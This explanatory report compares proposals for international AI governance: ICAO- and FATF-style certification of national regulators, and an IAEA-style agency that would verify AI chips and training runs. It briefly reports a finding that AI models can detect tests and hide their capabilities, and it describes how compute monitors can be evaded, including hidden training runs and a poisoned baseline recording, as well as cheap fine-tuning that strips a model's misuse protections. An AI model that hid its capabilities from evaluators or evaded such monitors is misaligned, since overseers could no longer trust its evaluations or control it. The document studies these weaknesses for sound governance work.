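The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that, in the Finnish government's view, the summit heeded Finland and Norway's appeal on frontier models.

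| Requested | Issued by the summit |
|---|---|
| Talks on a risk management framework, to be finished within a year | A call to action, with no legal force |
| Independent oversight of advanced models | An appeal for more investment in AI capacity |
| Company liability and a national "kill switch" | No binding rule on either |

A call to action does not oblige any state to negotiate. The General Assembly could open talks at any time by passing a resolution. The Dialogue's New York session in May 2027 falls halfway through the year that Guterres proposed. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

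## Certifying national regulators, as in aviation and finance

The risk management framework that Guterres wants would need a way to tell which governments were applying it. Aviation and finance have faced this problem for decades, because a badly supervised airline or bank can harm people in other countries. In both fields, an international body assesses how well each state supervises its firms, while national regulators supervise the firms themselves. If a country does badly, other states can turn away its planes or check money coming from it more closely.

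*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed the same arrangement for AI, called jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies that a state's own AI regulation meets an agreed standard. In forestry, by contrast, more than 40 organisations audit individual companies against the Forest Stewardship Council's standards, so a well-run company can earn a certificate even if its government is careless, which would not be possible under jurisdictional certification.

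### How ICAO audits aviation authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. It sets minimum safety standards, but national authorities license the pilots and supervise the airlines. ICAO's auditors check whether a state has adequate aviation laws and operating rules, and whether it handles licensing and fixes safety problems in practice. If they doubt that the state can properly oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft, they can record a "Significant Safety Concern". ICAO publishes each state's level of compliance.

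Individual states, rather than ICAO itself, enforce ICAO's standards against other countries' airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign aviation authorities and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's authority falls short of ICAO standards. China recognises foreign crew licences only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's, and the EU has a similar rule. A country whose airlines want to serve the largest markets therefore has to satisfy at least some of the standards.

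ICAO also helps states that fail its audits. After ICAO found a safety concern in a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and other countries donated courses. ICAO later declared the concern resolved.

To show that the system works, Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when states agreed to found ICAO, and 23 in 2019, despite a many thousandfold increase in passengers. But engines, navigation and training also improved over those 75 years, so the comparison does little to show how much the audits contributed.

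### How FATF lists countries

The G7, together with the European Commission and eight other countries, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Its network, including regional partner bodies, now has more than 200 jurisdictions and observers, according to FATF (2026).

FATF has 40 recommendations on the laws and institutions a country should have. Its evaluators also judge how well the laws work against 11 intended outcomes. A country can pass a good law on money laundering and still do badly if it rarely prosecutes anyone. The latest round of evaluations, which began with Belgium and Malaysia, puts more weight on results (FATF, 2025).

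FATF can place countries with serious weaknesses on one of two lists. Those on the "grey list" have agreed to fix the problems by set deadlines while FATF monitors them. Bulgaria joined this list in October 2023. By June 2026 it had improved its register of company owners and its investigations of organised crime, among other reforms, and FATF decided that it had done enough to justify an on-site check. It left the list that October.

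FATF's *grey list* (2026) had 22 jurisdictions in June. On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). That article mentions no additions, so 18 should remain. One of them is Vietnam, which FATF put on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

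The "black list" contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against the first two and to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar.

As with ICAO, national law gives FATF's lists their force. British banks and other regulated businesses must make extra checks on customers and transactions from black-listed countries. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) tells them to consult FATF's list directly, so changes to the list take effect in Britain without a new law. Grey-listing has milder consequences. FATF does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries and discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers. Since 30 June 2026, British law has automatically required extra checks only for black-listed countries, although businesses must still make them wherever they judge the risk to be high.

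### Whether listing works

Countries have changed their laws to follow FATF's recommendations. Trager and colleagues cite FATF's finding that 76 per cent of countries complied in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They add that money laundering trends are very hard to measure, so nobody can say with confidence how much crime the new laws have prevented.

It is less clear why governments respond. The usual explanation is that investors and banks avoid a listed country, or that its government fears they will. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) found that grey-listing led to a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows. Some earlier studies found little or no effect. In *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) describe the evidence as mixed and re-examine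 the statistical models that seemed to confirm the investor explanation.

Verastegui Lira (2026) returned to the question for the Inter-American Development Bank in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, noting that the answer is not obvious. One difficulty, according to the paper, is that banks may react while an evaluation is still under way, which leaves less change to observe on the day the list comes out.

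The dispute matters for AI because an international body could achieve a lot by publishing its audits if embarrassment and the fear of losing business are enough to move governments. If governments respond only to actual losses, the body would need large markets to exclude countries that fail the audits.

### The proposed International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues chose the second approach. Their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would work in four steps:

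1. The IAIO sets minimum standards for regulating civilian AI, working with national regulators and companies.
2. It audits each state to find out whether the state has put the standards into law and is able to enforce them.
3. It certifies the states that pass.
4. Certified states refuse imports of products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states. They also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those states.

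Under one standard the proposal gives as an example, states would license frontier models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before training, a developer would tell its regulator what data and hardware it planned to use, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. A data centre would account for its chips, protect the models it hosts, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed ones.

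The two numbers are reasonably consistent. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, a data centre with 1,000 of them would take about 12 days to reach the model threshold of 10^24 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act, and Trager and colleagues expected it to need adjusting as algorithms improved.

Fewer secrets leave a country if international inspectors audit its government and only that government examines its developers closely. An international inspector who learned how a leading developer trains its models could pass the method to a rival country. Some secrets would still have to leave, because the people who write the standards need to understand the latest models. Trager and colleagues suggest confidential briefings like those governments give the IAEA about other countries' nuclear programmes, but concede that states would still hold some information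 back.

Certification could also require states to enforce the trade restrictions. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, and each government would prefer that others make it. With this requirement, a state that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. But if one or two of the largest markets left, others might follow and the scheme could collapse.

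| | ICAO | FATF | Proposed IAIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | A state's oversight of aviation | A state's laws against money laundering and their results | A state's regulation of civilian AI |
| What it publishes | Level of compliance | Evaluations, a grey list and a black list | Certificates |
| What other states can do | Refuse flights | Require extra checks or countermeasures | Refuse AI products and withhold chips |

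### One state's route to a certificate

A company in a middle-income country might train a large language model in a local data centre. Hospitals in several certified states might then pay to use it to draft patient records.

The IAIO's auditors find that the country has a licensing law, copied almost word for word from the international standard, but its regulator has four employees and no right to see training records, and the data centre has never reported a customer. The IAIO refuses to certify the country. Hospitals abroad have to stop using the model, and the exporting country blocks the company's next order of chips at its border. The company may have tested its model thoroughly, but it is still penalised, just as a careful airline can lose its routes because of a weak aviation authority. The company now has a strong reason to lobby its government for stricter supervision.

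The country's parliament gives the regulator power to inspect records, fine companies and withdraw licences. Training enough specialists would take years, so the government asks the IAIO to monitor the company on its behalf. Trager and colleagues propose this service for states with few resources. The government still has to impose any penalties itself.

The auditors return, find that the new system works and certify the country. The hospitals can buy the software again. Access to chips is less certain, because the exporting government may have other reasons for refusing to sell them. The country must now also restrict its own AI trade with uncertified states, which could include a neighbour it depends on.

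If this process took as long as Bulgaria's time on the grey list, the company might go out of business before it was complete, and the standards would probably have changed by then.

### A standard to certify against

ICAO's auditors can rely on detailed, widely accepted rules for aircraft and crews, but no comparable rules exist for frontier AI. The UN's scientific panel found that models can sometimes detect tests and hide what they can do, and SaferAI found that leading companies had hardly defined how much risk they would tolerate.

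Trager and colleagues accept that certification has to wait until states agree on minimum standards. They argue that some standards are already feasible, such as tests for biased decisions or for whether a model gives instructions for terrorism. Auditors could also examine a regulator's powers, staff and enforcement record before anyone can reliably measure a model's safety. This would be useful, but the certificate would mean only that a competent authority was supervising AI, and governments might be tempted to present it as proof that their country's AI was safe.

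### Crashes and common interests

Aviation had unusually favourable conditions for agreement. Crashes were visible, investigators could usually find a cause, and an airline could not fly abroad without another country's permission to land. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in only about a month.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear energy, and that some governments might use an audit to study a rival's industry. They answer that all states still want to prevent threats to public safety, and that an accident in one country can damage an industry everywhere, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did for nuclear power. In 2023 they hoped governments would settle the new regime's structure within six months of that year's AI summit, but more than three years later no such body exists.

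Conditions have since become somewhat more like aviation's. The Hugging Face break-in gave investigators a serious incident to study, and large AI companies now want common rules because differing ones raise their costs. But states have not yet agreed on what a national regulator must do.

### The cost for poorer states

Most of the jurisdictions still on FATF's grey list are developing countries, although Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are on it too. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021, and all its deadlines have passed. Its government cannot simply decide to comply, given the difficult social, economic and security situation that FATF acknowledges.

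The proposed IAIO would offer training and expert help as well as monitoring, and either it or a separate body would share safe AI with countries that lack it. Trager and colleagues also want non-frontier states on the board. The training and help are a fair answer to the cost of running a regulator, provided richer states pay for them. They do less for a country that is refused certification. A country that sells no AI abroad would lose little from an import ban, but restrictions on chips and models could cut it off from the technology altogether, which many governments at the UN already see as the main danger.

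### Trade law and tracing

Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules probably would not forbid banning a country's products because of how it regulates AI. WTO agreements let states restrict trade to protect life and health, or their essential security interests, as long as the measure isn't arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism.

A WTO panel might ask whether the restriction was necessary. It would consider how important the aim was, how much the restriction contributed to it, how far it limited trade, and whether a milder measure was available. Trager and colleagues think that controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass if they really reduced the risks. That condition is hard to meet, since the UN panel found that people rarely measure whether AI rules work. A ban on a dangerous model would be much easier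 to defend than a ban on furniture designed using an uncertified model. Trade law clearly allows some restrictions on unsafe products, but it is less clear how far states may restrict a safe product because of how a company made it.

Tracing the use of AI could prove harder than the legal question. Airport officials know which country's authority supervises an arriving plane, but customs officers usually cannot tell which AI model helped to write a program or design a machine. People can also use many models over the internet without any goods crossing a border. Trager and colleagues point to techniques for recording where digital files come from, and acknowledge that export controls would have to change to cover software. The scheme would probably work best for chips and for direct access to large models, which have fewer sellers to watch.

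### Military AI and the largest states

The IAIO would not cover AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. One reason Trager and colleagues give is that private companies build most advanced models. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Arms control is also slow and often fails, so they would rather not make civilian rules wait for it. They expect civilian standards to influence military systems, which often use the same technology and suppliers.

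Leaving out military AI makes an agreement more likely, but it also gives states a way to evade its rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that national AI laws often contain the same exemption and that governments frequently leave their defence rules unpublished. An auditor would therefore struggle to tell whether a secret project had strict rules or none. The definition limits the loophole, since a company's model would not become exempt just because an army later bought it.

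A more serious weakness is that market access gives certified states little power over the countries that lead in AI. The threat of losing access works on a small country that needs foreign customers and chips, but a group of states that shut out American AI would lose many of the best models. Powerful states will sometimes accept outside judgement. FATF has evaluated its own founders, including Canada in 2026, though no G7 country is on either of its lists.

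Trager and colleagues suggest keeping the leading states involved by reserving board seats for those with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They would also consider starting with a small group of willing countries and adding others later. Both ideas would make it easier to begin, but they would also give the largest states considerable influence over the standards auditors apply to them.

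### The companies' offer at Évian

The idea of an international standards body returned in June 2026, this time from AI companies. On 17 June, AI executives joined G7 leaders and other heads of state for lunch at the summit in Évian. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a forum, possibly led by the United States, to set global standards for advanced models. Quartz (2026) reported that he wanted a standing body with "globally accepted standards for testing". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies.

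Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to let their rules diverge. Quartz reports that he also wanted them to jointly restrict chip sales to China and agree on common rules for who may use the most powerful models. These proposals resemble the IAIO's export restrictions, except that a country's access might depend more on its relations with the United States than on the quality of its regulator.

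At the meeting, President Trump and senior officials discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The administration has opposed global governance at the UN, but it apparently objects less to international standards when the United States would lead the body that writes them.

In the Brookings commentary *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler argues that governments should accept the offer, but that they and civil society should join the companies in the process, with governments overseeing it, and that the resulting standards should be enforceable. Wheeler also wants the standards to go beyond technical matters and cover how companies use their control of models and computing power, such as whether they let smaller developers connect to their systems. Auditors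 would check the companies' conduct.

Wheeler is right that technical standards alone would suit the companies, which would gain a uniform market without changing much else. Wheeler's use of FATF as a precedent for enforcement is less exact, because FATF evaluates governments and gets its force from how other governments and banks respond. Auditing companies' conduct would require regulators with legal power over those companies, which for most of them means US regulators. The proposal would therefore still need something like the IAIO's second step, an outside check on whether each national regulator does its job.

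China was not part of the discussion, and the G7 Research Group (2026) concluded that this exclusion left open whether the framework could claim universal legitimacy. A body of democracies could still write good standards, enforce them among its members and refuse Chinese AI products. But it would have no agreed right to examine how China regulates the companies that make those products.

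## An inspection agency modelled on the IAEA

International inspectors who could enter data centres would not have to depend on another country's regulator. On 22 May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an agency with this power in a post on the company's website. They expected the world to need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would oversee projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The founders wanted it to concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what a chatbot may say.

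Guterres said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only UN member states could create one. His recent requests are less specific. On 24 November 2026 he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify AI risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wants them to adopt a risk management framework. States could do both without creating an agency.

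The nuclear comparison returned in September 2026, during the contest to succeed Guterres. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports an AFP interview with Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga. She said that humanity's most important tasks were to give up nuclear weapons and make sure AI was regulated, and that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future. The interview, which also appeared in Lithuanian in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), contains no call for an inspection agency.

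Another candidate, Rafael Grossi, runs the IAEA and is sceptical. In *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), published by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, he said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, because it is almost impossible to grasp everything happening in Russia, China and the United States. He preferred setting common criteria and working directly with leading companies to obtain minimum guarantees. The headline, which translates as "Grossi opposed global control of artificial intelligence", goes further than his quoted words.

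### The bargain of 1957 and the treaty of 1968

The IAEA was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to check that states do not use the help they receive for military purposes. A country could get a research reactor or training for its physicists if it let inspectors see how it used this help, but a country that wanted no help could avoid inspection.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), a separate agreement opened for signature in 1968, closed much of this gap. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounts and inspections, on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology and negotiate towards disarmament, but did not have to open all their own material to inspection. The treaty also bars its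 members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards apply. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

The exemption for nuclear powers makes the IAEA an awkward model for AI. The IAEA does its most thorough work in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, which lead the field. Nuclear rivals have inspected each other without an agency in between. American and Russian officials visited each other's sites under the START treaties, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia halted these inspections in August 2022.

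### Accounts, seals and significant quantities

Routine safeguards work in four steps:

1. A state declares its nuclear facilities and material, and tells the agency how each facility is designed.
2. Each facility records what arrives, what leaves and what remains, and the state reports the totals.
3. Inspectors compare the records with the reports, then count, weigh and sample the material.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras reveal whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents.

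A plant that starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 150 kg and ships 140 kg should end it with 410 kg. If inspectors measure 408 kg, they have to decide whether the missing 2 kg is a measurement error or a theft.

The agency judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. (Uranium-235 is the form that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235.) Inspectors use the figure to determine how small a loss they need to detect. Accounts alone cannot always reveal a loss that small. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also need seals and cameras.

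Accounts also cover only what a state has declared. Since 1997 the agency has offered states an Additional Protocol. States that join provide more information, admit inspectors to more places at short notice and let them take samples that can reveal traces of secret work. Joining is voluntary, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies as a weakness of the system.

When inspectors find a problem, they report it to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. The agency cannot impose trade sanctions or use force. The Board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a proposal for either measure.

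### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors and uranium at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, during the 1980s. At the same time, Iraq was secretly working on a bomb, partly in other buildings there. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them much wider access. They then dismantled it, and their earlier failure to detect it led to the Additional Protocol. Their later work in Iraq was more accurate. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and also found no evidence of one.

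Nuclear accounting exposed a false declaration in North Korea. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. North Korea refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites, and the IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium plants the following year but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the NPT and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

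The agency missed Iran's secret nuclear work until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Inspectors confirmed violations, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions and negotiations led to a deal in 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. Wasil and colleagues note that, according to IAEA reports, Iran was still complying when the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran later began to break the limits.

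On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing some 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and UN sanctions returned in September. By November inspectors still had not been able to verify what had happened to the stockpile.

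Inspectors did better with declared material than with secret sites, and governments decided what happened after a discovery. But a treaty without inspectors can do worse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and Wasil and colleagues point out that defectors, rather than the convention, exposed the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme.

### What an AI agency would count

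*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out one of the most detailed plans. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether companies and data centres met them, and help more countries benefit from the technology. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the plan's equivalent of the NPT, members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Belfield's agency could eventually inspect data centres directly, whereas the certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues would audit governments.

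| Nuclear safeguards | AI version | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Chips give off no radiation |
| Enrichment plants | Large data centres | Most of their work is ordinary business |
| Enriching uranium | Training a frontier model | Anyone with the finished model can copy it |
| Significant quantity | Compute threshold | The right threshold changes as methods improve |
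| Help with reactors and medicine | Access to models, skills and computing power | The help may itself be dangerous |

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units. If a data centre starts the year with 50,000 chips, receives 10,000 and scraps 4,000, it should have 56,000, with no measurement error. But a correct count proves much less for chips, because the danger from a chip depends on what it computes, whereas plutonium is dangerous in itself.

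The agency would therefore also need to track how chip time is used. In a 30-day month, 56,000 chips provide about 40 million chip-hours. The operator might declare 30 million hours for serving customers, 8 million for training and the rest as idle. If a tenth of the declared customer hours were secretly used for training, that would be 3 million chip-hours. At 10^15 operations a second, this is about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. An agency that counted every chip correctly could still miss a training run of that size within a month.

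### Registers of chips

A register would give each advanced chip a unique number and record every transfer, from factory to data centre to scrapyard. Belfield thinks it could begin with reports from Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that key chip producers should also register their factories with a central verifier.

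Random audits could reveal that chips had gone missing. Auditors would not have to find every missing chip, since a secret frontier training run needs a great many. A verifier could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which would take longer if someone had moved the chip to another continent.

Setting up a register is mostly administrative work, and Belfield considers the companies fully capable of it. But paper records are easy to forge. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case in which a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Owners would also need to report chips they had bought before the register began, and even a complete register would not show how any chip was being used.

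### Inspectors and cameras in data centres

Inspectors could visit a data centre, compare its chips with the register and look for tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 verification and control methods on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative, and puts site inspection in the first group. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors install their own cameras facing the chips to make sure that nobody adds, removes or modifies any between visits.

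Some of the inspection equipment still needs work. The IAEA uses tamper-resistant cameras, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that they are not sold commercially. The paper found an ordinary security camera that seemed suitable, but could not confirm that the camera recorded the place and time of each image.

Undeclared sites were the IAEA's biggest problem in Iraq and Iran, but an AI agency might find such sites more easily. Belfield expects the largest training runs of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Electricity records could point to such a site, and infrared images could show its heat. However, inspectors could not tell AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing from power use alone. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Smaller sites, or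 one run spread over several of them, would be harder to notice.

### Checking what the chips computed

The hardest task is verifying an operator's account of its computing. Cloud providers already collect useful data for billing, including chip-hours, power and network traffic. Ansari cites software that used such data to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where operators were not trying to deceive it.

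*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a laboratory test from November 2026 of a way to catch operators who try to cheat. A sensor attached to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a model for users. Software learned these patterns and then flagged anything that looked different. When the operator alternated secret training with permitted work, the software caught all 188 episodes, usually within a few seconds. The method needs no examples of cheating, so it can catch tricks inspectors have not thought of.

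The monitor depends on an honest initial recording of permitted work. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's sensitivity. The monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. False alarms would also be a problem in a large data centre. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is few for one chip, but if 56,000 chips each had such a monitor and the rate stayed the same, inspectors would face more than 6,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine signals from many chips before acting on any of them.

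*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a check on a whole data centre instead. The verifier records the time and a hash of all traffic entering and leaving the site. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier can later ask the operator to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. The operator doesn't have to reveal everything in advance, but it can't falsify its traffic history afterwards.

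These methods are promising but not ready to support a treaty. Kimpson used a small model on a single chip and did not test the detector against an operator who adapted their evasion methods to it. Ansari places cryptographic proof of what a training run involved among the least mature methods.

### Meters and locks inside chips

A chip could also keep its own record. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers these counters weak evidence against a determined cheat, because they are meant for finding faults and people can access them through the chip's basic software. A more secure design would use a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor all data going to and from the AI chip. Another would spread thousands of tiny locks across the chip, each allowing a fixed amount of computing before it needed a new licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1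 per cent of an H100.

Such mechanisms could measure a training run directly or stop it at an agreed limit. Nobody has built a working prototype of the meters, according to a study that Ansari cites. Another study estimates that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and widespread use another 4 years. An effort that began in 2026 would therefore finish between 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries by then, making it harder to put the same mechanism in every chip.

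This delay would be a serious problem if a chip had to be tamper-proof. Ansari argues for a more modest standard, borrowed from the IAEA, that tampering must leave evidence. The agency's seal does not stop anyone from opening a container, but a broken one gives inspectors a reason to ask questions.

As a cruder fallback, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors could check fairly easily that the chips were off, but a government that agreed to this would give up a great deal of ordinary computing.

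### Software that anyone can copy

Diverting plutonium leaves less in a state's declared store, but copying an AI model leaves the original intact, so checking inventories would not reveal the copy. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and people can run smaller ones on their own computers. Gomes cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to undermine a model's protections against misuse.

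Belfield replies that the agency would monitor training, which needs data centres large enough for inspectors to find. This is a good answer until a company publishes a model's weights or someone steals them. After that, counting chips helps much less, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. An inspection agency would therefore also need rules on security and on releasing weights. Even with those, it could do little about models already in circulation.

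### Ordinary uses of the same chips

The same chip can be used to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or simulate the climate. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, argues in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that a comprehensive ban would be almost impossible to verify, because developers keep advanced work secret, huge numbers of people use AI, and companies build it into many other products.

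He is probably right about a ban on AI in general, but an agency that covered only the largest data centres would have a much smaller job. Belfield and colleagues estimated that the best AI chips make up about one in 400,000 chips. Uranium, like AI, has civilian uses, and the IAEA has always promoted the industry it inspects.

Nuclear inspectors can measure what they are worried about. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where no comparable measurement reveals in advance whether a system will cause harm. An AI agency could verify that a company had kept to a limit on computing, but not, with the same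 confidence, that the resulting model was safe.

### Private companies

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and ran the early nuclear industry, whereas private companies develop most frontier AI. Critics conclude that a treaty between states would leave out the most important developers.

Private ownership of AI companies would not necessarily prevent inspections. States already admit IAEA inspectors to privately owned nuclear plants, and a government that joined an AI agency could likewise require its companies to admit inspectors. The number of companies is also manageable. Belfield expects oversight of frontier AI to involve 5 to 10 of the world's largest firms. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the main items on the nuclear export list.

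Private ownership makes it unclear who should make the declaration. An American company might own a data centre in the Gulf and rent it to a customer in a third country. The host government can let inspectors in, but it may know nothing about the model running on the chips. The agency would probably need reports from both the owner and the customer, and a rule for cases where they disagree.

### More capability from each chip

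Eight kilograms of plutonium will be just as dangerous in 20 years, but a fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit. The panel would track models' scores on a broad set of tests and lower the limit when a new model matched an older one's scores using less computing power. The European Commission can similarly change the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a new law.

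Revising the limit solves the legal problem, but each time the limit falls, more data centres become large enough to need inspection. Eventually the sites would be too small and numerous to find. Belfield accepts that the case for such an agency would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, ended the need for huge data centres. An inspection agency may therefore be most useful for gaining time while frontier training still needs equipment that is hard to hide.

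### Secrets

Trager and colleagues propose auditing governments, but inspections inside data centres could expose more secrets. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection blocked arms control agreements during the Cold War. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

Inspectors can do a good deal without seeing a model, and the operator would keep the weights and the training data. They can count chips, check a few random racks for tampering, measure electric current from outside, or store hashes that do not reveal the data. A rival could still learn something useful from the layout of a data centre and the timing of its work. An inspector who found a discrepancy would also need to look more closely. The operator would have the strongest reason to refuse at that stage,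 which is when North Korea refused.

### Slow bargaining and no power to punish

The IAEA gained its current powers gradually. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states did not agree on the model for full inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency opened. Even the early negotiations followed years of failed efforts, including the Baruch Plan. Belfield finds this history encouraging because it shows that a weak agency can grow stronger. He would start with joint testing by national AI safety institutes, then move to common standards, remote monitoring and trial inspections. But if AI keeps improving at close to its present speed, many generations of models would appear during a similar delay.

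Enforcement is a harder problem. If an AI agency referred violations to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. Belfield's chip agreement would avoid the veto by cutting off violators' access to chips. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country that lost access would soon fall behind.

As with certification, the threat of losing access to chips would work on countries that import them, such as the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, but hardly on the United States. It would matter less to China, which already faces American export controls, although an offer to relax those controls might interest its government. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. Such an agency could keep advanced chips from careless developers elsewhere, but it could not reassure the United States and China about each other, and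 that reassurance is the best reason to copy the IAEA. Countries refused chips might also see the agency as a repeat of the NPT's division between countries allowed a technology and those denied it.

### The 2025 review of the nuclear analogy

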